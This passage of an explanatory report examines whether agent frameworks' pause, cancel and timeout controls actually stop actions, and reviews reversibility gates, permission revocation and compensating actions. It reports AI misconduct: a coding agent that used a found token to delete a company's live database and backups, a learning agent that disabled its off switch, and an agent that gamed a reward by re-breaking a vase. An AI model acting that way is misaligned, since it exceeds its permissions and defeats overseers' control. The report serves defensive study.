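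The evidence on actual running times is indirect. On May 19, 2026, Anthropic added the elapsed time to the notice that a background subagent has finished, and its example showed a run of 3 hours, 2 minutes and 5 seconds. This was not a measurement, but the company evidently considered such a run plausible. The two-hour gaps between checks on long background jobs also make sense only if some jobs last for most of a day.

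Another change lets sessions run longer with nobody present. Claude subscribers have a usage limit that resets after some hours. When they reached it, the session used to stop until they came back, which happened to make them check in on it. Since August 17, Claude Code has continued automatically when the limit resets, unless the user turns this off.

Ten background commands of two hours each, run one after another, take 20 hours without breaking any rule, like the chains of bounded tasks discussed earlier. The remedy is a shared limit on the whole job, and Claude Code has two partial versions of it. An operator can set a maximum cost in dollars for a run, and companies that host sessions on their own machines can set a number of minutes after which the host ends a session. On September 3, Anthropic changed the second limit so that the host pauses sessions that are only waiting for their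 user instead of ending them. Paused sessions resume with the user's next message.

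## Whether pausing, cancelling and timing out stop an agent's effects

A time limit protects people only if the agent's actions stop when time runs out. According to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026), an automatic stop at OpenAI failed in September 2026 and the run continued for about two and a half hours. A stop can also fail less visibly, when software reports that it has paused or cancelled a task but one of the task's actions goes ahead anyway.

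Developers often build agents on a framework, a software library that connects a model to its tools and runs the steps of a task. Frameworks usually include controls for asking a person's approval, cancelling a task or setting a deadline. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six widely used open-source frameworks. Each framework let through at least one kind of action that a person would have expected a control to prevent.

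### What people expect from a stop

Khan sets out the expectations as a contract with four clauses:

1. While a task is paused for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. When a paused task resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. After the software reports a cancellation or timeout, none of the task's actions takes effect.

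None of the frameworks formally guarantees this. Khan infers the contract from the names of the controls and from their documentation. According to LangGraph's documentation, for example, developers can "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", and the graph is the whole workflow. Khan therefore describes the failures as a mismatch with what people expect, and leaves it to each framework's developers to say whether the failures are bugs.

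Testing the contract requires defining when an action takes effect. Khan uses the commit point, after which the tool can no longer withdraw the action. An email tool reaches this point when it hands over the message for delivery, and a payment tool when it sends the request that takes the money. An agent may therefore draft a refund during a pause without breaking the contract's first clause.

This makes the limit much easier to specify than low impact, which Armstrong and Levinstein struggled to define. A tester only has to compare the time of the commit point with the time of the stop. But the contract doesn't cover anything that happens afterwards, such as what a customer does after reading the email.

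### An approval that holds only one branch

Suppose a shop's agent handles a request for a $200 refund. Its workflow runs two branches in parallel to save time. One asks a manager to approve the refund, and the other sends the money. The developer assumes that a pause stops both.

1. The two branches start in the same step.
2. The first branch asks for approval and pauses.
3. The second branch sends the $200.
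4. The manager reads the request and rejects it, but the money has gone.

Putting the payment after the approval on the same branch makes the payment wait for approval, but a parallel branch could still email the customer that the refund is on its way. The same thing can happen in a workflow without branches if a model requests several tools at once and only one of them needs approval.

Khan tested the frameworks with very small programs that contained no AI model, so the results depended only on the framework. Each program added a line to a log at its commit point. Five of the frameworks can ask for approval before an action, and in all five a parallel action went ahead during the pause. CrewAI asks for feedback only after a tool has run, so there was no pause to test.

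| Framework | Parallel action during a pause | Repeated action on resumption | Action after a cancellation | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | On a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | On a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | On a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | On a worker thread | No |
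| CrewAI | No approval before actions | No result | On a worker thread | Action finishes late, then the timeout appears |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions still take effect when a workflow pauses for approval. Each had between three and eight tasks, including one approval request and one to three logged actions. LangGraph works in steps, and each step runs every task that is ready. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 actions that followed the approval on its own branch.

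LangGraph's pause works only after the current step has finished. A faster manager would not help, because the action takes effect before the framework can receive an answer. Khan confirmed this by varying the length of the pause from zero to two seconds, and the action went through in all 20 trials at each length.

Developers can apply this result by placing every action that depends on an approval after that approval. This slows the agent somewhat, and it works only when developers know in advance which actions depend on the approval. When a model chooses its own tools, it determines which actions run together.

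### How often models act in parallel

Khan gave several models ten tasks, each with one sensitive tool and two harmless lookup tools. GPT-4o requested the sensitive action together with a lookup in 14% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, and a DeepSeek model in none. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 8% of runs overall, but in 90% of runs on one cleanup task.

Four models then ran live in LangGraph, for 300 runs each, on the three tasks most likely to cause the problem. The sensitive action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. With GPT-4o, the action also took effect during the pause in 121 of 300 runs in LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 in LangGraph.js.

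Whenever a model issued the approval request and the sensitive action together, the sensitive action went through. This is expected because the test workflow put the two on separate branches, and Khan says the result follows from the mechanism. The 215 failures therefore mostly measure how often models act in parallel on tasks chosen to encourage it, and they don't estimate how often failures would occur in ordinary use.

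Khan also used τ-bench, a benchmark by other researchers that is closer to ordinary use, in which an agent serves the simulated customers of a shop and an airline. GPT-4o and Claude used tools in 431 turns. In 71 of these they requested a change that would need approval, and they never requested a lookup in the same turn. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then make changes one at a time. Claude never requested more than one change at once, while GPT-4o did so in nine of the 52 turns in which it requested any.

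Khan calls the everyday risk latent because the framework does nothing to prevent the failure, but models seldom trigger it. How often they do depends on the task. When a job needed two independent changes, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Tasks with multiple changes are common in τ-bench, where 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two. GPT-4o was two years old when Khan tested it, and a newer model may behave differently.

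Users' complaints are consistent with this. Khan found 13 public reports of stop controls failing, some about repeated actions and some about tasks that kept running after being cancelled. Five concerned parallel approvals, but none described an action taking effect while the user was still deciding. This may be rare, or users may not find out when it happens.

### Resuming without doing things twice

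When someone approves a paused task in LangGraph, the framework reruns the task from the beginning. If the task charges a customer's card and then asks whether to ship the order, approving it charges the card a second time. LangGraph's documentation warns developers about this. The other three frameworks that Khan could test keep the results of finished work and don't repeat it.

One response is to move to a durable-execution engine, software that records each completed action so that a long workflow can survive a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a well-known engine of this kind. When a new worker rebuilt the workflow from its history, it reused the recorded result, so the action took effect only once.

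Temporal did not solve the other problems. A parallel action still went ahead during the wait for approval, though Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest otherwise. An action that overran its deadline still took effect after the timeout. Cancellation worked only if the action regularly reported back to Temporal, because that is how an action learns that it has been cancelled.

Even a careful record has a gap, because a program can crash after it acts and before it writes down that it has acted. *Nexus* (2026), a paper by Nexilume Research about running agents across cloud servers and personal devices, includes a test of this. The testers crashed an agent just after an outside service had completed the third of six stages. They repeated this six times with each method of recovery:

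- With no record, the agent started again from the beginning and repeated 18 stages in total.
- With a record that made the agent pause when an outcome was unknown, nothing happened until the testers told it to retry. It then repeated one stage in each run.
- When the outside service also recognized repeated requests by their identifiers, the agent continued on its own and there were no repeats.

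The third clause therefore depends partly on whoever receives the action. For example, a bank knows whether it has made a payment, but the agent's log may not record the payment.

### Why cancelled code keeps running

Much agent software is asynchronous code, which returns control to a scheduler whenever it has to wait, such as for a website's reply. In Python, the scheduler can deliver a cancellation at these points. Khan tested tools written this way in three Python frameworks, and they stopped cleanly in all three.

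Synchronous code doesn't yield control until it finishes, so frameworks often run it on a worker thread alongside the main program. Cancelling the task doesn't interrupt the thread. In all five Python frameworks, the caller was told that the task had stopped, but the tool on the thread then completed its action. In JavaScript, even asynchronous tools kept running after cancellation, because the language has no way to interrupt an operation already under way.

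The person pressing the cancel button usually can't tell whether the running code will stop. The screen may show the same message when cancelling stops a web search tool as when it fails to stop a tool that pays invoices.

Languages and their libraries differ a good deal here, as *A Design Space Exploration of Async/Await* (2026) shows:

- JavaScript and C# have no built-in way to cancel a running task.
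- In Swift, a running task can check whether someone has cancelled it.
- Python's standard library, asyncio, sends a task one cancellation signal. The task can catch the signal and go on to do more asynchronous work.
- Trio, another Python library, sends the signal again whenever a cancelled task tries to do more asynchronous work.
- Two systems for running asynchronous Rust code, Tokio and Smol, throw the task away without informing it.

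Discarding the task is the firmest of these options, but it gives the task no chance to clean up. For example, a task discarded after sending only some of the invitations to a meeting can't warn the people who received them. In these Rust systems, the developer would have to put the cleanup outside the task.

Timeouts have the same problem, since a timeout is usually a cancellation triggered by a clock. LangGraph and the Microsoft framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan applied a deadline from outside, and the action still took effect after the deadline. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had finished. The OpenAI framework rejects a time limit on a synchronous tool because it couldn't interrupt the tool. This is inconvenient, but it lets developers discover the problem while they are writing the program.

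Developers can also run a tool as a separate process, which the operating system can kill at any moment, but killing it won't recall a request that has already left the machine.

These differences remained in November, when *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the controls in newer versions of several frameworks. The OpenAI framework still left synchronous tools running after a cancellation, and CrewAI had no cancel command, only limits on time and repetitions. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

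### Asking a program to stop itself

In cooperative cancellation, a program has to check for a cancellation and stop itself. *Nexus* measures what happens when a program doesn't check. The test program had 12 stages, and at each one it waited a fifth of a second and wrote a record. The testers cancelled it after the third record, in 24 runs.

In half of the runs, the program checked for a cancellation before every write, and it always stopped after stage three. In the other half, it never checked and finished all 12 stages, making eight or nine of its writes after the system had answered the cancellation request.

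The system recorded all 24 tasks as cancelled and charged nothing for any of them, so an owner could not tell from the status or the bill which tasks had carried on. The owner would have to check what the tasks act on, such as the file, the mailbox or the bank account.

How much a program can still do after a cancellation depends on how often it checks whether it has been cancelled. If it checks before every email, it can send at most one more, but if it checks before each batch of 500, it may send almost the whole batch. The work between two checks is in effect the duration cap on a cancelled task, and whoever wrote the program chose it. If that was a coding agent, the agent decided whether to include any checks at all. Frequent checks also take time, though the paper does not measure how much.

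### A gate that every action must pass

Khan argues that a framework has three options when an approval request and an action share a step. It can run the actions one at a time, which is slower. It can let the action run during the pause. Or it can use a component that doesn't follow the step's schedule to hold each action until there is a decision. Khan built such a component, SoundGate, as a separate program outside the framework.

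A short piece of code around each tool contacts the gate before the tool acts. It sends the identifier of the run, a name for the action, such as "refund for order 1234", and whether the action needs approval. The gate then works through a fixed list:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action in this run, refuse.
3. If a person has already rejected the action, refuse.
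4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release. In the shop's workflow, the branch that sends the money would wait at the gate, so the manager's rejection would prevent the payment. The framework can still run its branches in any order, and a leftover thread can finish its calculations. Lookups don't go through the gate, so the agent can keep reading while an action waits.

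When every sensitive action went through the gate, it let none through during a pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. To measure the gate's overhead, Khan ran 20 τ-bench shop conversations with automatic approval. The gate released all 20 changes the agent requested, taking a median of 1.1 milliseconds for each, in conversations that lasted more than half a minute. A version that saves its decisions to disk takes around ten milliseconds. The agent's success differed with and without the gate in eight of the 20 conversations, and sometimes it did better with the gate. Khan attributes this to randomness in the models, which is likely, but 20 conversations are too few to rule out a small effect from the gate.

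The larger task is making sure that no action avoids the gate, because the guarantee covers only actions that pass through it. The code around each tool is only 22 lines in Python, but a company has to find every tool that can affect the outside world. A forgotten tool will act without any check, and nobody will notice. To prevent this, Khan has the operating system block all of the tools' network connections except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time anyone uses it. A tool can also act by writing a file that another program picks up, so files and other local channels need their own restrictions. Khan demonstrated both the network and the local restrictions on Linux.

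Testing and formal checks also revealed two mistakes in the gate itself, which Khan corrected. One allowed the gate to release the same action twice, which it is meant to prevent.

If the gate stops working, the actions that depend on it stop too. If the reviewer never answers, an action waits indefinitely unless the company adds a timer that eventually rejects it. Claude Code handles dangerous deletions this way, whereas its optional question timer lets the agent proceed.

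A crash can make the gate too strict. The gate records a release before the tool acts, so if the tool crashes in between, the gate will refuse the retry and the customer won't get the refund until somebody notices. This still meets the "at most once" requirement in the third clause, which allows for no refund at all.

Some actions have more than one commit point. For example, a hotel may reserve money on a guest's card and charge it later. The gate treats these as two actions, so rejecting the charge leaves the reservation in place. Releasing the money would require another action to compensate for the first. The next section covers these compensating actions.

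### When the work has moved elsewhere

The gate can refuse a cancelled run's later actions because each one carries the run's identifier. By the time someone stops a long-running agent, it may have passed work to services with their own credentials and queues. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how this makes the usual signs of a successful stop unreliable.

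In one example, an agent makes a reservation with a provider and leaves a message in a queue for a remote worker. The owner cancels the task, receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's access token and sees the agent's process exit. The remote worker then reads the message and completes the reserved action. Shutting down the worker would prevent this, but it could also interrupt a legitimate job for someone else.

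Zhu and Wang's protocol withdraws the permission behind the original task:

1. A central ledger retires the permission, so nobody can use it to grant new ones.
2. Every service that can carry out an action sets up a fence. From then on, it rejects any request that relies on the retired permission.
3. The services account for the actions they accepted before the fence and for messages still on their way.
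4. Work that has another valid permission may continue, but it must first switch to that permission explicitly.

There are three possible verdicts: the permission can no longer cause an action, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient. Missing evidence never counts as success, however long the wait. The Nexus system used the single label "cancelled" without distinguishing these cases.

In the tests, the fence was essential to stopping an action that a worker already had under way when the stop came. The action still went through in both cases that relied on cancelling the task alone. It also went through when the permission was retired without a fence. When the permission was retired with a fence in place, the service rejected the action in two cases out of two. The fence also worked after the ledger restarted, and against a process that had opened the ledger before the permission ended.

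These were among 17 small test cases on a local simulation, with no real outside provider. If a provider can neither install a fence nor report what it has accepted, the verdict remains "insufficient evidence", however well the rest of the protocol works. The protocol also doesn't undo anything a service accepted before installing its fence.

Agents can also spread effects by sharing information, without passing on any permission. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a smart home where a planning agent gave an assistant a faulty schedule. If an alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking it prevented every faulty lamp command. If the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, blocking the schedule left 13 faulty commands per run, the same as doing nothing. Canceling queued commands would hardly have helped, because the agents had not yet issued most of the harmful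 actions that a stop could still prevent.

Blocking every device prevented the faulty commands but also shut down an unrelated automation, which operated two other devices every five seconds and never read the schedule.

Zhan and colleagues' system records which agent has read what. It withdrew only the assistant's permission to use the lamp, so the faulty commands stopped and the automation continued.

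Tracing influence this way takes time. In a larger test with 63 agents, the records reached the central controller tens of seconds late, and 21 of 22 runs had faulty actions after the alert.

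## Requiring that actions can be undone

A reversibility requirement ensures, before an agent acts, that someone can undo the action if the agent is stopped too late. Unlike a duration cap, it covers actions that take only a moment. But it needs a definition of "undo", and the most natural one would forbid a lot of useful work.

### What counts as undoing an action

In research on automated planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that came before it. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, describe each state as a set of true facts. If a[s] is the state that results from taking action a in state s, a reverse plan π has to satisfy

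π[a[s]] = s.

Suppose a robot switches off all the lamps in a house. It can always undo this by switching back on the lamps that were on before, but those vary from case to case. Faber and colleagues call an action uniformly reversible if one fixed plan undoes it in every state under consideration. Those may be all possible states, the states an agent can reach from its starting point, or the states that meet some condition. Switching off all the lamps is not uniformly reversible, so the robot needs a record of which lamps were on.

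Finding out whether a reverse plan exists can be hard. According to Faber and colleagues, the question is NP-complete for uniform reversibility in all states, even with a limit on the plan's length. No known method answers every question of this kind quickly.

Reversibility can also be a matter of degree. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) define R(x; y), the reachability of state y from state x, as the highest average value of γᴺ that an agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away scores 0.90, a state 100 steps away scores 0.37, and an unreachable state scores zero.

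Krakovna and colleagues also show why a rule shouldn't demand exact restoration. A ban on irreversible actions would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette, even if its owner wanted one. Breaking the eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase while crossing the room, and only people's preferences make the first acceptable and the second not. Exact restoration can also fail over trivial differences. An agent that pushes a box aside and then pushes it back ends up on the other side of the box. A "good enough" standard would ignore this, but someone has to decide which differences don't matter. Armstrong and Levinstein met the same difficulty when they tried to define low impact.

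### Early attempts in reinforcement learning

A robot that learns by trial and error needs someone to put things back after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy, the reset policy, to do this. Before each action, the software estimates how well the reset policy could restore the starting state afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the software blocks the action and the reset policy takes over.

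In a small grid world, raising the required estimate from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. A simulated arm that pushed a puck learned somewhat more slowly than usual, but eventually earned as much reward with half the manual resets. A simulated cheetah near a cliff earned more reward with about a tenth as many manual resets. But the reset policy also has to learn, so it can miss a dangerous state early in training.

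Other researchers estimated reversibility from the order of events, an approach that Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, presented as a way to keep robots from damaging themselves. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes the calculation, in which software goes through recorded runs and measures how often one of two states comes after the other. A share near 1 suggests that the agent can't go back, and a share near 0.5 suggests that it can go either way. The method needs no human labels, and in simple tasks, agents using such estimates learned to avoid irreversible failures. But the estimate depends on how the agent behaved in the recorded runs, so closing a door looks irreversible if the agent never reopened it.

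The estimate also fails when nothing moves. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, give the example of an object that has fallen to the floor out of a robot's reach. The scene looks the same forwards and backwards in time, so the software can't distinguish a permanent loss from a harmless pause. The agent in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) instead used a classifier trained on labeled examples, and called for help when the classifier labeled the agent's state irreversible.

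Krakovna and colleagues allowed irreversible actions but made them costly. Like Armstrong and Levinstein, they subtracted a weighted penalty from the agent's reward. Their penalty, d, measures lost options:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here s is the current state, s′ is a comparison state, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. A simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can get back is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. The penalty here grows with the damage, but unevenly. Suppose a room has ten vases, states differ only in which ones are intact, and γ = 1. Breaking one vase makes half of the possible states unreachable, so d = 0.5. Breaking all ten raises d only to 0.999, so the first vase adds about as much to the penalty as the other nine together.

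The choice of comparison state, s′, can also create bad incentives. When s′ was the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt, which kept a customer from eating it. When s′ was the world without the agent, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each step with doing nothing for that step alone. But the exact calculation is practical only in very small worlds. In another test that used the agent-free world for comparison, the agent disabled its off switch under three versions of the penalty that counted only lost options.

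Shaik and Venkataraman tested such methods in settings where mistakes are harder to reverse. In one of their simulations, a moving point has to get past a region that pulls it in, and a setting between 0 and 1 controls the region's size. At the highest setting, agents with learned resets, including Eysenbach and colleagues' method, got stuck in nearly every run. No agents got stuck when the pull was weak enough to escape. If an agent never gets an outside reset, one such mistake is enough to trap it for good. If its risk of getting stuck is 1 in 1,000 at each step, its chance of still being free after 10,000 steps is less than 0.01%.

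They also built a shield that overrides actions that seem likely to lead to a dead end. At a setting of 0.25, the shield reduced the share of runs that got stuck from 63% to zero and raised the success rate from 25% to 50%. At 0.75, 88% of runs got stuck with the shield and 89% without it. A shield with perfect information about which states were recoverable never let the agent get stuck, but at settings of 0.75 and above the agent never reached its goal either.

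A check on reversibility has to come while the agent can still choose another action. In a simulation with a robot arm that had perfect knowledge, the object still fell off the table in 95% of runs at a setting of 0.8, because the arm couldn't get in front of the object once it was sliding.

### Sorting an agent's tools

For software agents, the obvious time to check is before each call to a tool. Two proposals from 2026 have people sort the tools into classes in advance. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, published four classes in April:

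- Idempotent actions leave the world unchanged, like reading a file. (Programmers use the word more broadly, for any action that has no further effect when repeated.)
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent can create a file and then delete it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable result. An agent can cancel a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one that costs far too much.

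The reversibility ratio of a task is the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. Zhai and colleagues use it to predict how hard it will be for an agent to adapt when a user changes the request partway. The ratio doesn't reflect how often the agent uses each tool or how much damage the tool can do, so a task with 19 tools for reading files and one for wiping a database has a ratio of 0.95.

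In November, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed five classes and suggested a rule for each:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
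| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorization |

R1 applies only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. R3 also covers any change to access rights, passwords or the availability of a service.

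The gate that applies these classes works as follows:

1. The software looks up the proposed call in a registry. The class can depend on the details, so a database tool may get a lower class for a simple query than for an update.
2. If a call has several effects, the highest class counts. A call that the software doesn't recognize counts as R4.
3. By default, the gate asks a person about R2, R3 and R4. It leaves R0 and R1 to whatever permission rules the agent already has.

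An operator can lower a private file edit to R1 by having other software save a copy of the file first. If the gate receives no confirmation of the copy, the edit keeps its original class.

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools, with 333 labeled R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. These labels are drafts, and the check on them was weak. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of AI-suggested ratings. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry and 67 were higher. The sample included all 31 tools labeled R1, and only one kept that label. People may often call an action restorable without checking all the conditions.

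Many toolmakers already publish hints under the Model Context Protocol, which can mark a tool as read-only, destructive or affecting the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for 481 tools. The classes matched the registry for 363 tools and differed for 118. For 20 tools, the hints would have let the agent proceed where the registry required approval, and ten of these had a read-only hint but were labeled R4 in the registry. For another 41, the hints would have required approval where the registry didn't. No hint corresponds to R2, because the protocol has no hint for compensation.

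The next table applies both sets of definitions to four common actions.

| Action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a private file | Reversible if the old version survives | R1 with a confirmed copy, up to R4 without one |
| Delete a database | Irreversible if there is no backup | R4 if there is no backup, R3 if only the provider can restore it |
| Email a customer | Compensable by sending a correction | R4, because an outsider receives the content |
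| Pay a supplier | Irreversible once the payment settles | R2 if a refund is available at a known cost, otherwise R3 or R4 |

The schemes differ most on email. Zhai and colleagues ask whether a user can still change the plan, and sending a correction may be enough to do that. Waghmare and Sufi treat the email as disclosure, which a correction can't undo. Their test is better for a safety rule, because an email that reveals someone's medical records does its harm when the recipient reads it. The drawback is that a person has to approve every message to an outsider.

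### Compensating actions

Database engineers have long used compensation for jobs that take too long to run as a single transaction. In a pattern called a saga, each step has a compensating action that offsets it. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel but then can't get a rental car. The software cancels the hotel first and then the flight, perhaps for a fee. Like Yudkowsky's abort subplans, the cancellations have to be available before the agent starts.

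*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that apply this idea to AI agents. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions while planning a job and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken. After each batch, it uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep the changes or have an "undo agent" reverse them.

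Zhai and colleagues studied how much an agent should undo when a user changes the request. Their software looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, goes back to just before it, and continues from there. In 144 runs of each method with simulated tools, this selective method discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for undoing everything and starting again. Quality was about the same, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, but the selective method used about 17% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

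A compensating action can fail, for example because the hotel refuses the cancellation or the agent's permission has expired. Simulated tools don't have these problems, so the experiment measures how well the rollback rule works when every compensation is available.

### When the undo fails

Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo commands on real software, with made-up data. In one test, an agent edited a file, a colleague then changed a different paragraph, and the software restored the version from before the agent's edit. This removed the colleague's work along with the agent's mistake. A method that compared the old, edited and current versions removed only the agent's change. If the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, it left the file as it was for a person to resolve.

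They found similar problems in Git, a program that records successive versions of code. Their registry labeled a commit, which saves a version, as restorable because a "soft reset" undoes it. The reset worked for an ordinary commit. But when the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset brought back the files but lost the markers of the unfinished merge. If a colleague had made a commit in the meantime, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

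Deleting a table that the agent had created returned a database exactly to its starting state, but also deleted a row that someone else had since added to the table. Exact restoration can therefore be the wrong goal as well as an unreachable one. The aim should be the state that would exist if only the agent's mistake were missing.

The same action can also be reversible on one computer and not on another. When the agent closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft, reopening the tab recovered plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. Classifying actions by tool name can't capture these differences.

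Outside a test, people also react to an action's effects before anyone undoes them. Suppose an agent mistakenly lowers a price from $100 to $10 and corrects it an hour later. The shop still has to deal with 40 customers who ordered at $10.

Several reversible steps can add up to something irreversible. Suppose a company has two copies of a file. Deleting either one is reversible as long as the other exists. If the software checks both deletions before carrying out either, it will approve both and the file will be gone. The planning definition rules this out only if someone judges each step in the state where the agent takes it. In that case, an agent that can undo its second step and then its first can undo both.

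Disclosure can also result from two steps that are each harmless on their own. Reading a private file changes nothing, and neither does requesting a web page, but an agent can put the file's contents into the address of the page it requests. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore includes a session guard. Once an agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved the destination.

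Fees also add up. A $20 cancellation fee is limited and known, but 500 cancellations cost $10,000. An approved budget controls the total better than classifying each action separately.

### The PocketOS deletion

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database quotes the founder's account of what happened:

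1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which is a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in the login credentials.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. It found an unrelated access token that allowed every operation in Railway's programming interface (API), including deletion.
4. It made one API call. Nine seconds later, the live database and the backups on the volume were gone.

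The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion required no confirmation and that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. The newest backup PocketOS could recover on its own was three months old. Railway later recovered the data.

No practical time limit would have prevented a nine-second deletion. A reversibility rule could have, if it had covered the call and classified it correctly, but neither was certain. The agent used a token it had found, not a deletion tool it had been given, so a gate that checks only registered tools might have missed the call. If the agent sent the call through a general tool for running commands, the gate would have had to work out what the command would do. Treating every unfamiliar command as R4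 would have triggered a request for approval, but a hurried developer might have approved it without reading it.

Tom's Hardware quotes Railway's explanation that deletion through the API took effect at once, while the same deletion on the company's website could be reversed for 48 hours. Someone who knew only the website, or who knew that backups existed but not where Railway stored them, would have wrongly classed the deletion as reversible. Requiring a confirmed copy in a separate place would have exposed both mistakes before the deletion.

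Railway's recovery of the data suggests that R3 was the correct class in hindsight. PocketOS couldn't have relied on the recovery, since its own staff had no way to restore the volume.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the company had built most of its protections into the parts of the product that people click through, while agents tend to use the API. In the code the post describes, a request to delete a volume only schedules the deletion. Railway enforces this delay, so it works even if an agent bypasses every gate on the customer's side.

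But if an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before anyone returns to the office. A longer delay would help, but it would use more storage and keep data that a customer may have asked the company to erase.

### Approvals and refused tasks

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often their gate would require approval by applying it to recordings of 2,158 agent runs from two benchmarks, all made with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, or for 22% of the agent's calls. A much simpler rule, which requires approval before every action that changes something, would have done so 1,895 times, so the five classes saved no approvals. The agent completed its task in 770 of the runs without an attack, and the gate would have interrupted 85% of those at least once.

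The gate did better at catching attacks. In the other 949 runs, the benchmark had planted malicious instructions in the data the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action in 29 of them. Their gate would have required approval for all 29 actions, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. A rule that required approval only for the most severe actions would have needed 1,087 approvals in the runs without an attack, but would have caught only nine of the harmful actions. The gate caught 11 more than the simpler rule because it treated web requests as a way to leak data. A recording can't show whether a person would have refused those 11 actions.

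Kang and colleagues' gate refuses actions that score too low on reversibility, instead of asking about them. Before an agent makes a change, the gate searches a set of handwritten rules for a sequence of steps that would undo it, and scores each step. A step that exactly reverses the change scores w, the rule author's confidence in it. A step that only compensates for the change scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss represents something like a fee. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks the change if that score is below 0.80. With w = 0.95, a compensating step with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes, while one with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.76 and is blocked. A sequence of ten compensating steps that each score 0.855 also scores 0.855, so the gate does not account for small losses adding up.

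They tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18. For the shop, five of the six did worse, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate often blocked returns and exchanges there, which customers may have been entitled to. A simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation scheme raised the score in seven of the 18 combinations.

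The airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. When Kang and colleagues removed every rule except those for exact inverses, the gate blocked almost every change to a booking, because the airline had no such rules. One of the weaker models still gained 0.087 in that test, about the same as the 0.080 it gained with the full set. Weak models may do better when they make fewer changes. Kang and colleagues point out that task scores don't measure prevented harm, so their results are better evidence of how much the gate hinders tasks than of how much it protects.

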